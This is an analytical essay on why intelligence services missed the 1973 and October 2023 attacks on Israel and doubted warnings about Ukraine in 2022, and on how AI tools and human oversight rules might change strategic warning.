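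Technology explains the collapse of the defences better than it explains the rejection of the warnings. Officers could read Jericho Wall without better sensors, and V. worked in the country's most technically advanced intelligence unit. But confidence in technology probably affected how officers interpreted silence. Dawn's *Israeli military admits 'total failure' on Oct 7* (2025) describes the military's summary, in which investigators found that for years nobody had challenged the belief that Israel would have ample warning if Hamas's intentions changed.

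That belief can badly distort an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Hamas is preparing an attack, and then hears nothing more. If the service would detect such preparations 95 per cent of the time, the silence lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would detect them only 30 per cent of the time, because it no longer listens at weekends or to walkie-talkies, the chance is still about 15 per cent. The Shin Bet managers who expected further intelligence were reasoning as if the service had the higher detection rate. Israeli leaders made a similar mistake in 1973 if they were reassured by devices that were switched off.

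The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas explains more of the surprise. The Turgeman committee found that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, according to a summary by Israel National News. The committee put a mistaken picture of Hamas first among six causes. The official summary, quoted by JNS, states that the information "could and should have led to an alert". Officers thought that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor had the ability to start one. These two beliefs reinforced each other, since Hamas's drills would look like a show if it could not invade, and its growing abilities would seem less urgent if it did not want to.

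The belief had some basis. Hamas stayed out of Israel's fighting with another Gazan group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and again in May 2023. Its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, had spoken in 2018 of the futility of fighting a nuclear power, though Stein writes that he began to change his mind by the spring of 2021. The Israeli military acknowledged that Hamas also used deception to strengthen the belief, in the summary covered by Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The same summary found that Israeli analysts had lost much of their knowledge of Hamas's culture, religion, language and history. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees groupthink and contempt for the enemy in both 1973 and 2023.

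Organisational barriers kept the evidence from people who might have read it differently. Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, had previously headed both military intelligence and Southern Command, but he first heard of Jericho Wall after the war began. Some senior officers who studied the 2022 version did not know that its core dated from 2018. Ynetnews reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan. That is plausible, but four senior commanders were briefed on the 2022 plan, and intelligence leaders dismissed it as unrealistic. Wider distribution would have helped only if some of the new readers had disagreed with the intelligence leaders.

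Stein puts more weight on politics. Netanyahu's coalition depended on far-right parties that prioritized settlements in the West Bank, and a Hamas government in Gaza helped keep the Palestinians divided. Netanyahu therefore had little reason to question the view that Hamas wanted quiet. In the summer of 2023, two intelligence agencies warned that enemies saw Israel's internal disputes as weakness and might go to war. He discounted the warnings, which conflicted with his political aims.

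This explains well where the troops and the listeners went. It explains Jericho Wall itself less well, because Stein also finds that no report of the 2022 plan reached the prime minister or the defence minister, though Ynetnews reports that Netanyahu learned of the earlier version in 2018. Military intelligence had also been wrong about Hamas before the far-right parties joined the government in December 2022. But the evidence may understate the role of politics, since the military's inquiries could not question politicians.

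The mistaken belief about Hamas is the best single explanation, because it explains why reports were rejected even after they had reached the right officers. The other three explain why so few people were in a position to correct that belief and why the attack did so much damage. However, the inquiries searched for warnings that came true, and nobody has published how many of the junior officers' warnings about Gaza proved false.

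### Which link broke, and could an algorithm have held it?

The table applies the five steps of the warning chain to both cases:

| Step | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Mostly worked | Obtained the plan, but missed much of the final preparation |
| Processing | Mostly worked | Unclear; little public evidence on transcription |
| Assessment of likelihood | Failed | Failed |
| Decision to warn | Came only hours before the attack | No warning of an invasion |
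| Persuasion | Worked on the last morning, too late | Junior staff could not convince their superiors |

No inquiry has tested what a better algorithm would have changed, so the answers here are inferences.

Automation would have helped collection by covering low-priority targets cheaply. The attack began on a Saturday morning, when Unit 8200 was not covering Gaza. Software can transcribe intercepted radio at any hour, and a current language model could pick out unusual conversations for an Arabic-speaking officer on call. Israel may therefore have used too little automation in collection, as well as trusting automation too much. But software could have transcribed the walkie-talkie conversations only if the unit had kept intercepting them, and it had stopped because its officers did not expect to learn anything useful.

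Better processing would probably have changed little in 1973, when analysts could see the Egyptian army across the canal. In 2023 a program could have compared each new report from the border with Jericho Wall and shown how many parts of the plan Hamas had rehearsed. V. did this herself for the drills she studied, but a program could also have included the drones, the replicas and the changes to Hamas's artillery, and kept the results in one place.

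A program would have been most valuable in the assessment, where it could have kept estimates of Hamas's ability and intentions apart. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Hamas could mount a mass invasion, and a 10 per cent chance that it would do so within a year if it could. Multiplying them gives a 0.2 per cent chance of an invasion within a year. If the drills raise the first figure to 80 per cent, the chance of an invasion rises to 8 per cent, even though the analyst's view of Hamas's intentions has not changed. Separate estimates would have made it harder to dismiss evidence about ability by pointing to evidence about intentions.

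This would have worked only if the starting estimate had been above zero. Stein writes that intelligence officials were convinced there was "no chance" of a significant ground attack, and multiplying zero by any amount of new evidence still gives zero. A program's designers could forbid estimates of zero, but they would have asked the same officials for the starting figures. A language model that learned about Hamas from Unit 8200's finished reports would also have processed many statements that Hamas was deterred.

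A program might have interpreted the SIM cards no better than the officers did. Hamas had activated them before earlier exercises, so a model trained on that record would have given them little weight as evidence of an attack, much as it would a neighbour's yearly exercise on the frontier. Its best chance of doing better would have been to combine them with the air force's report, the date and the drills of the previous months.

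Even a weak combined signal could have justified waking the soldiers at the border and moving them to their positions. If the chance of an attack that morning was only 2 per cent, the effort would still have been small compared with the losses it might have prevented. Officers reportedly decided against raising the alert on the ground because they feared Hamas would notice. A program could have issued the order automatically if commanders had agreed on a threshold beforehand, but in 2023 they would probably have set it for a raid by several dozen men. Oren's proposal, under which leaders follow the machine's assessment unless someone refutes it, would have helped only if that assessment did not rest on the leaders' own assumptions.

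Persuasion would have been the hardest step for an algorithm to improve. In 1973 military intelligence explained away photographs and troop counts for days, and then a human source convinced the government within hours. In 2023 the officers who called V.'s analysis imaginary would also have been among the first to receive a program's analysis.

### Can a machine tell when an assumption is out of date?

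Itai Shapira, a retired colonel in Israeli military intelligence, thinks warning should cover "relevancy gaps" as well as the enemy. This is the Israeli military's term for serious mismatches between how an organisation sees the world and how the world is. The concept of 1973 had such a gap once Sadat decided to fight without the aircraft.

Shapira takes the idea from the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir, who called the 1973 attack a fundamental surprise because it showed Israelis that their view of their own strength was wrong. Bar classed the same attack as a situational surprise, since the army had considered war with Egypt possible. Lanir's definition is more useful here because it directs attention to a state's beliefs about itself, such as its confidence in a barrier, which a list of enemy activities would not include.

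In Shapira's account, Israel's policy towards Gaza rested on several beliefs of this kind. Leaders thought that earlier operations had shown Hamas how damaging war would be, that the barrier had convinced it that raids were pointless, and that Qatari money and permits to work in Israel had given it something to lose. Military intelligence and Shin Bet warned in 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening in general, but they apparently did not apply this warning to Hamas. The head of military intelligence's research division expected an attack from the north.

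Shapira's remedy starts with the Key Assumptions Check, an existing method in which analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgement and examine each one. He would extend it to commanders, so that intelligence officers would also test a general's belief that his own policy is working. He gives this job to people, and wants officers and commanders to do it together because an intelligence service cannot change a policy by itself.

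A language model could do much of the preparatory work. It could read years of assessments and plans, list the claims on which they depend, and write down what the service would expect to see if each claim were false. It could then search new reports for those signs and record when anyone last found good evidence for the claim. Had Israel done this for Gaza, the results might have looked like this:

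| Assumption | What could have shown that it was out of date | Could software have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamas cannot mount a mass attack | Drills that matched the captured plan | Probably |
| The barrier will hold | The plan to knock out cameras with drones | Probably |
| Israel will hear the preparations | Cuts at Unit 8200 and the closure of Hatzav | Yes, from Israel's own records |
| Hamas does not want a war | Sinwar's change of mind | Doubtful |

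The third assumption was the easiest to check, because the evidence was in Israel's own staffing tables, which nobody in Gaza could falsify. An indicator list would have left it out, since closing an Israeli unit is not an enemy activity. The last assumption was the hardest to check, because Hamas's decision to stay out of the fighting in 2022 and 2023 was consistent both with fear of Israel and with saving its forces for a larger attack. A program could have flagged that the evidence fitted both explanations, which would have been useful when officials were treating it as proof that Hamas was afraid.

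The main practical difficulty would be false alarms. A large army depends on hundreds of assumptions, and there is always some evidence against most of them. If a program flagged 50 a month, commanders would soon ignore it. The program could rank assumptions by how much damage would follow if they were wrong, which would have put the one about the barrier near the top. Researchers would need to test the ranking on assumptions that remained true as well as on the famous failures.

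A service could also run the check and still get the wrong answer. In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to question its basic assumptions about Hamas. The teams largely agreed that Sinwar was being pragmatic and did not want escalation. The military also found in 2025 that its estimates had lacked critical internal review, according to the Center for Israel Education. A program could schedule such a review every month and attach the evidence, but it could not make a commander take it seriously.

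Shapira warns that intelligence officers might instead adjust their findings to suit commanders, and that a broader idea of warning could make it unclear who is responsible for it. The first danger remains. In August 2026 the October Council, which represents bereaved families and survivors, reported that Israeli security personnel were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). Even if a program flagged a general's assumption as out of date, someone who is afraid to raise warnings would probably have to tell him.

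## How analysts and leaders treat a machine's warning

Officers called the analysis of Hamas's drills by V., a sergeant, imaginary. If a program had given the same warning, they might have trusted it even less, or far too much. Researchers cannot test this in a real surprise attack, so most of their experiments ask people to identify aircraft, approve air strikes or answer questions with a machine's help.

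### Wrong alarms, wrong all-clears and ignored alarms

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, describes several ways people can misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). People may also use a machine too little, often because it has raised false alarms. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

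A government that accepts a false alarm mobilises needlessly, while one that accepts a false all-clear or ignores a correct alarm is unprepared when the attack comes. Being unprepared usually does far more harm than mobilising needlessly, unless the government responds to the false alarm with an irreversible act, such as a pre-emptive strike.

Whether analysts do more harm by trusting the program's silence or by ignoring its alarms depends on how often it detects an attack. The model in the earlier example raised the alarm before 90 of 100 attacks. Suppose that analysts working alone would have noticed five of the other ten, but now miss them because they treat the program's silence as proof of peace. If they also dismiss one in three correct alarms, they miss another 30 attacks, so ignoring alarms does more harm in this example.

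An enemy who knows what the program watches can reverse this result. If his precautions cut its detection rate to 40 attacks in 100, trusting the program when it gives no alarm leads to 30 more missed attacks, while dismissing one correct alarm in three leads to about 13 more. The enemy plans a surprise attack to escape notice, so a false all-clear is the most dangerous error. It is also the hardest to catch, because there is no alarm for an analyst to question.

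### Is that aircraft hostile?

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Its data are now fairly old, collected in 2022 before most people had used a language model. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

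Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The rates fit that conclusion, but the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often right.

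Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the others. In only those rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the others, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

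The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing. Military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but so may young people's growing familiarity with AI in the three years between the surveys.

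Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant changed an answer, and they seem to have included nearly every easier round with an AI adviser. In many of the supposed rejections, the participant probably already had the right answer and the AI agreed with it.

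The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. An AI that called an enemy aircraft friendly gave an explicit but wrong all-clear, whereas a warning program that missed an attack would give no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A program that watches a peaceful border will be right almost every week for years, so analysts may trust its lack of alerts most just before an attack.

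Accidents show that military crews can trust a computer too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and its operators were used to relying on its automated settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the computer's correct identification of it as civilian.

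### Serving soldiers and AI advice

A more recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of an AI military targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study.

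People may be more careful in an experiment than in a war. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong.

If officers were equally wary of a program that recommended mobilisation, they would ignore some correct alarms. Doubting a machine's choice of target leads an officer to hold fire, which may save civilians, but doubting its warning of an attack means the reserves are not called up. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which gives a cautious officer another reason to wait.

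Soldiers may also pay little attention to a machine's advice. Based on their experiments on ethical choices in battle, researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that AI decision aids may have no discernible effect on their users.

None of these experiments shows how analysts work with a language model. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) came closer with a test of 29 serving German soldiers, most of them students on an intelligence course. The soldiers were given 50 news articles and had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Western governments and Syria's allies gave conflicting explanations of the attack. Fourteen soldiers had a tool that answered questions with references and summarised articles, and the other 15 had only a keyword search.

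The soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without it. The average gap between their probability estimates and those of seven experienced analysts was also about 18 per cent smaller. The gains were clearest on short factual questions, and the researchers found no reliable difference on questions that needed an argument about ambiguous evidence. They did not plant errors in the tool's answers, so the experiment did not test whether soldiers would notice a mistake.

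### Confidence when data are scarce

In early 2020, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) ran a small test, which Defense One reported in an article carried by Nextgov, *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020). Four analysts and an AI program had to determine whether a particular ship was in American waters. The analysts used four methods and the program used two, and all concluded that the ship was.

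The agency then removed the tracking signal that ships broadcast, which left mainly social media posts and other public reports. It expected the analysts to become less certain, but the machine lowered its confidence more than they did. Terry Busch, the programme's technical director, added that the machine "still thinks they're pretty right".

The headline overstates this result. The test involved one ship and four analysts, and Busch gave no confidence figures. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the conclusion has become less reliable, and a test on one ship cannot show that. The test is also far too old to apply to current models. Busch warned against handing defence intelligence over to software, because his team had seen a machine "retrain itself to error".

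In a September 2026 podcast from the US Army War College's War Room (2026), the agency's chief AI officer still described the commercial AI tools it uses as a way to help analysts rather than replace them.

Analysts may be overconfident even when a machine is cautious. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 study by researchers at French and Italian universities, who gave people AI advice that was mostly wrong. Accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 per cent.

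The advice was so bad that the fall in accuracy is unsurprising. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for warning. An analyst who admits to not knowing why an army has requisitioned railway wagons is likely to ask for another satellite pass, but one who has read a fluent explanation may not. However, the participants were not intelligence analysts, and the Israeli experiment suggests that military personnel may be harder to persuade.

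### When agencies share a model

A government can protect itself from one analyst's mistake by asking several agencies. Suppose three agencies each miss one attack in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same attack only once in 1,000. But if they all rely on one model that also misses one attack in ten, and assume no attack is coming when it gives no warning, all three will miss the same attack one time in ten.

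Agencies that use different models may still make the same mistakes if the models learned from much of the same text. A draft that passes from one agency's program to another's can also create false confirmation, and an analyst who starts from that draft may never consider an explanation it left out.

A leader who does not know that the agencies share a model will give their agreement too much weight. Suppose the prime minister in the border example thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of attack. Each agency gives an all-clear in nine out of ten cases when no attack is coming, but also in one out of ten when one is. Three independent all-clears would lower the chance to 0.03 per cent. Three from the same model count as one, which lowers it only to 2.7 per cent, about 80 times as high. In the earlier table of measures, a 2.7 per cent chance is enough to justify recalling railway reservists,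 but a prime minister who believes the chance is 0.03 per cent would not even cancel leave.

Different agencies will probably use some of the same models because there are few suppliers. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made agreements to provide models for American defence or intelligence work, and Palantir's Maven already serves both the Pentagon and NATO. Buying from different companies would help only if their models made different mistakes. An intelligence service could check this by testing the models on the same past cases and counting how often they got the same case wrong.

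### Why governments doubted the warnings about Ukraine

Intelligence agencies openly disagreed before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The CIA and Britain's MI6 sent Kyiv official memos with alarming new assessments in October 2021, according to NDTV's summary of a 2026 Guardian investigation. Copple dates the warnings later. If the October date is right, Rhombus Power's claimed four-month forecast had little or no lead over the agencies. By December, American officials were telling The Washington Post about Russian plans for an offensive with about 175,000 troops, according to *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI.

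Other governments accepted much of this evidence but not the conclusion. An unnamed German official told the Financial Times that Berlin agreed with Washington and London that Russia had everything in place to invade, but interpreted the information differently. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that German intelligence thought some military action was possible but rejected the idea of a full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv until the missiles landed. In another article, Hvylya quotes a senior Ukrainian official who recalled the French and Germans telling President Volodymyr Zelensky, "Don't listen to this, it's all nonsense."

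Zelensky had his own reasons for doubt. He feared that public talk of a bigger war would cause panic, and suspected that Putin wanted this, according to *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*, another summary of the investigation. In November he sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to pressure Russia.

The need to protect secret sources made the warnings harder to believe. Washington could share photographs of tanks at the border, but these could mean either a bluff or an invasion. Intelligence on Putin's intentions would have been better evidence of which he planned, but sharing it with allies risked losing the source. The allies therefore had to trust the intelligence agencies' interpretation of evidence they could not fully examine.

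The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with false claims about banned weapons. In *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, Bayoumi blames those claims for the disbelief that met American warnings about Ukraine in 2022. Bayes' rule shows how much such a memory can matter. Suppose a minister thinks an invasion is 10 per cent likely, and that American agencies would warn of it in 90 per cent of cases if it were coming and 5 per cent if it were not. A warning should then raise the minister's estimate to 67 per cent. If memories of Iraq lead the minister to put the false-warning rate at 45 per cent instead of 5, the estimate rises only to 18 per cent.

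Iraq is only part of the explanation. Zelensky feared panic, and German analysts had reached their own view of Putin. Still, the calculation shows how two careful governments could respond differently to the same warning.

President Biden could also question the person who gave him the warning. *A War Foretold*, the Silicon Curtain newsletter's account of the same investigation, describes him asking the CIA's director, William Burns, for a yes or no. A leader can ask an official how he knows and what would change his mind, and can notice if he hesitates. But a conversation can also mislead. After talking to Putin for six hours in February, President Emmanuel Macron of France announced that he had "secured an assurance" against escalation.

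### Could a machine be as convincing?

A program could help with the problem of sources by linking every claim to the report behind it. The Israeli targeting experiment suggests that such detail would make officers more willing to trust the program. But the program's owners would still have to hide some of those reports from allies. Two governments could each run the same program on their own secret evidence and exchange only the probabilities it produces, though any flaws in the program would then affect both.

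A language model can also answer questions, and in some respects it is easier to examine than an official. An analyst could remove one doubtful intercept, rerun the estimate and see how far the probability falls, whereas an official cannot forget a report on request. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced it, so tests like this would be more informative than asking for an explanation.

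Burns put his reputation at risk with his answer, and a leader can take that kind of risk as a sign of how sure an official is. A program's warning offers no such sign, because the program faces no consequences if it is wrong. Someone who operates the program could vouch for the warning and accept the consequences, but the leader would then be relying on a person again.

Erskine and Miller (2026) suggest in *Computer says, “war”* that leaders may trust AI systems too readily. They expect existing AI to have two kinds of influence on decisions to go to war. An automated defence system could start a conflict by itself, for example by responding to a cyberattack. More often, a decision-support system would give predictions or recommendations to the people who make the final choice. They consider this second use "imminent and inevitable", partly because governments fear falling behind their rivals.

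Their main worry is that people mistake fluent language for judgement. In their view, a language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next and does not seek the truth or reflect on its advice. A leader who thinks otherwise may defer to it or hold it responsible for the leader's own decision. A promise to keep a person in charge does not remove this risk. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still shape what those people believe about an incoming attack.

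Erskine and Miller's account of how language models work is weak evidence about how often the models' forecasts are right. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy directly, and the best AI systems now roughly match expert humans on public questions. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel are evidence against the assumption that people simply defer to AI, but nobody has run a comparable experiment with heads of government.

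The argument about responsibility is stronger because it holds even if the program is accurate. It also applies when the program rates an attack as unlikely. A leader who did not want to mobilise could point to a forecast of 3 per cent and blame the program if the attack came. But 3 per cent might have been a good estimate, and the leader would still have been responsible for deciding that the risk was low enough to ignore.

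### Trust from a published record

A program with a long public record might deserve more trust than an official. Ministers usually judge officials by their rank, manner and a few famous successes or failures, but anyone could score a program on hundreds of published, dated forecasts.

An official may be as good as a program at warning of attacks, but a minister has far less evidence of it if the official has given only a few warnings. If the official has given five warnings and four came true, the usual 95 per cent range for the official's true success rate is about 28 to 99 per cent. If the program has given 100 warnings and 80 came true, the range is about 71 to 87 per cent.

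The aircraft experiments suggest that some people would respond to such a record, since the cadets heeded well-tested advisers more. But Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an AI's testing made much less difference to people who distrusted AI in general. They also cite research showing that a failure increases distrust even of a system that is normally very reliable.

False alarms would make the record look worse than it was. The warning model described earlier is right in only about one alarm in 23, and a minister who saw 22 false alarms in a row might switch it off. If each alarm had given the chance of attack as about 4 per cent, the same record would show that the model's estimates were sound. The service would therefore need to publish its probabilities, not just a list of alarms.

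Even then, the record would be only indirect evidence of how well the program could foresee a hidden attack, since a service cannot publish many of its secret forecasts while they still matter. In the autumn of 2021, Paris and Berlin might have found a program with such a record harder to dismiss than the CIA, because the program would have made no claims about Iraq. But if the Americans had run it on secret intelligence, the French and Germans would still have had to trust the Americans' account of the evidence they had given it.

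## What an intelligence service must do to keep human judgement in warning

Someone has to vouch for the evidence behind a program's warning, and an intelligence service can do that only if its staff can still check that evidence. They need time, access to the sources, a way to disagree, and enough practice to notice a mistake. Protecting these costs money and slows the work, and much of the evidence that it is worthwhile comes from past failures rather than controlled trials. Services are also under pressure to move faster. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in the summer of 2026 that the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

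### American and NATO rules in late 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets their standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Under the directive, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations, especially when an unlikely event would do great harm. They should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong.

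Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent. These terms are poorly suited to warning. In the earlier example, the alarm meant a 4.3 per cent chance of attack, enough to justify recalling railway reservists. An analyst following the directive would have to call that "almost no chance" or "remote", and a prime minister reading those words would probably not recall anyone. A warning should therefore also give the number, along with the probability that would justify each measure.

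Agencies review their finished reports against the standards. In *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) asks whether the rating scale for these reviews is reliable and valid. It would be unreliable if two reviewers often gave the same report different scores, and invalid if high scores did not correspond to good analysis.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the agencies received in January 2025, sets the rules for AI, which Directive 203 does not mention. Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions based on AI, and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings. Agencies must audit their systems, register their models, follow ODNI's guidance on AI ethics and, unless secrecy prevents it, mark data that AI has produced or substantially influenced. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* lists six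 principles, including "human-centered development and use".

This directive took its minimum practices for managing risk from a memorandum by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not mention Directive 505, so the directive's rules about staff may still apply. The new memorandum also called for a replacement policy on AI governance by 3 September, but the government does not appear to have published one. ODNI had already begun work on a framework to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

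Trump's memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI lawful and for protecting civil liberties. It does not settle who would be accountable if a program missed an attack.

NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises accountability, explainability, reliability, traceability, governability and risk management, as Dennis Phua notes in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. An intelligence service still has to turn such principles into procedures that an officer on night duty can follow.

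### Who may issue or withhold a warning

Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, Shin Bet managers held back a source's report, and on the final night before it, military secretaries decided not to wake the prime minister or the defence minister. Each decision may have seemed minor to the person who made it. Written rules can make such decisions harder to take casually.

The rules could allow one named officer on each shift to issue a warning without a superior's permission. Two people would have to agree to withhold a warning, and they would record their reasons and their estimate of the chance of attack. Unless they renewed their decision, it would expire after, say, six hours, and the warning would go to the next level. A program could issue warnings for minor measures such as cancelling leave, but it would not be allowed to withhold a warning that an officer wanted to send.

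These rules would send more false alarms to the top, and some would make later warnings less credible. The KGB's reports of blood drives show what can happen when officers must pass on things they think meaningless. Requiring a probability with every warning would help, because an officer could then pass on a report and add that it probably meant nothing.

Leaders should approve the rules themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as work that leaders delegate because they cannot watch an enemy's missiles or attend a foreign government's meetings in person. If a service hands part of that work to a program, the leaders who delegated it need to know which part.

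### Four questions before acting

Even a correct warning can lead to a harmful response. Phua worries that AI will deliver warnings faster than leaders can work out what the events mean. A government might sensibly move troops as a precaution, its neighbour might take this for preparation for war, and each would then be reacting to the other's precautions. Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

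1. Is the response visible to others?
2. Is it reversible if later information changes the assessment?
3. Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
4. Does it narrow future options before leaders are confident about what is happening?

In the border example, the answers might look like this:

| Measure | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
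| Redirect a satellite | Hardly | Yes | No | No |
| Cancel leave | Slightly | Yes | No | No |
| Recall railway reservists | Probably | Within days | Few | Slightly |
| Mobilise fully | Yes | Slowly, at great cost | Yes | Yes |

A program could safely trigger the satellite pass or cancel leave, but leaders should decide on mobilisation themselves.

The questions favour quiet measures, which cannot deter a neighbour who does not notice them, and Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. Phua also relies on false alarms from 1983 and 1995, without claiming they show that AI will cause similar crises. It is therefore better to let the answers raise the threshold for a measure than rule it out. Full mobilisation had a cost of 8 and averted a loss of 80, so its threshold was 10 per cent. If it would also provoke an attack in a quarter of the cases where the neighbour had not planned one,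 and each such attack caused the loss of 20 that remains after mobilisation, the threshold would rise to about 15 per cent.

### Writing down an estimate before seeing the machine's

An analyst who sees the program's estimate first may never find out what she would have thought without it. The service can require her to enter a probability and her main reasons before the software shows its figure. If she enters 30 per cent and the program gives 4 per cent, one of the estimates may omit the evidence about the railway wagons, and someone should check. If she had seen the program's figure first and entered 6 per cent, nobody would have investigated the difference.

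If each estimate takes ten minutes, doing this for all 200 of a service's daily forecasts would take 33 hours, a full day's work for about four analysts. The service would do better to reserve it for questions where the answer could cross a threshold.

Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment used this order for everyone, so it could not show whether answering first protects people from bad advice.

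After a few hundred questions, the service can also use the records to compare the Brier scores of the analysts' first estimates, the program's estimates and the final estimates. If the final estimates are worse than the program's on some type of question, the analysts should leave those questions to the program.

### Looking for what the filter discarded

The filter in the earlier example discarded 990,000 items a week, and ten of them were relevant. A manager might check it by having analysts read a random sample of 10,000 discarded items a week, which is as much reading as the filter's whole output. Each discarded item has about a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the analysts will find no relevant items in about nine weeks out of ten.

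Finding nothing would also prove very little. Even if the filter had missed 100 relevant items instead of ten, the sample would contain none of them about 36 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, analysts would have to read about 256,000 items, which would take more than 200 people a week.

Planted test items are much more efficient because the service already knows they are relevant. Staff might write 100 realistic reports, for example on requisitioned wagons or ammunition trains, and mix them with the raw material. If the filter passes 95 of them, its true detection rate for items of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 per cent. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

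The service must keep a secret register of the planted test reports and remove them before they reach an assessment. Otherwise, a report of an invented ammunition train could start a real alarm. The test also covers only what its writers thought of. A filter could let through every planted report of tanks and still discard reports of railway wagons, so the writers should include railway specialists and others who do not build filters.

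Analysts can also read the discarded items that scored just below the filter's threshold. If five of the ten missed items were among the 20,000 highest-scoring discards, reading half of those discards would find 2.5 of the five on average. This would not find evidence so unusual that the filter gave it a very low score.

### Tracing every claim to its source

To prevent false confirmation, the software can link each claim to the reports it came from and, where known, to their common origin. Directive 505 already requires agencies to keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs as far as practicable. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network.

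Two proposals go further. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) wants agencies to separate AI's contributions from people's and to describe the prompts analysts used. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes keeping a searchable log of the whole analysis, including the rejected hypotheses and the doubts about sources that a finished report normally leaves out.

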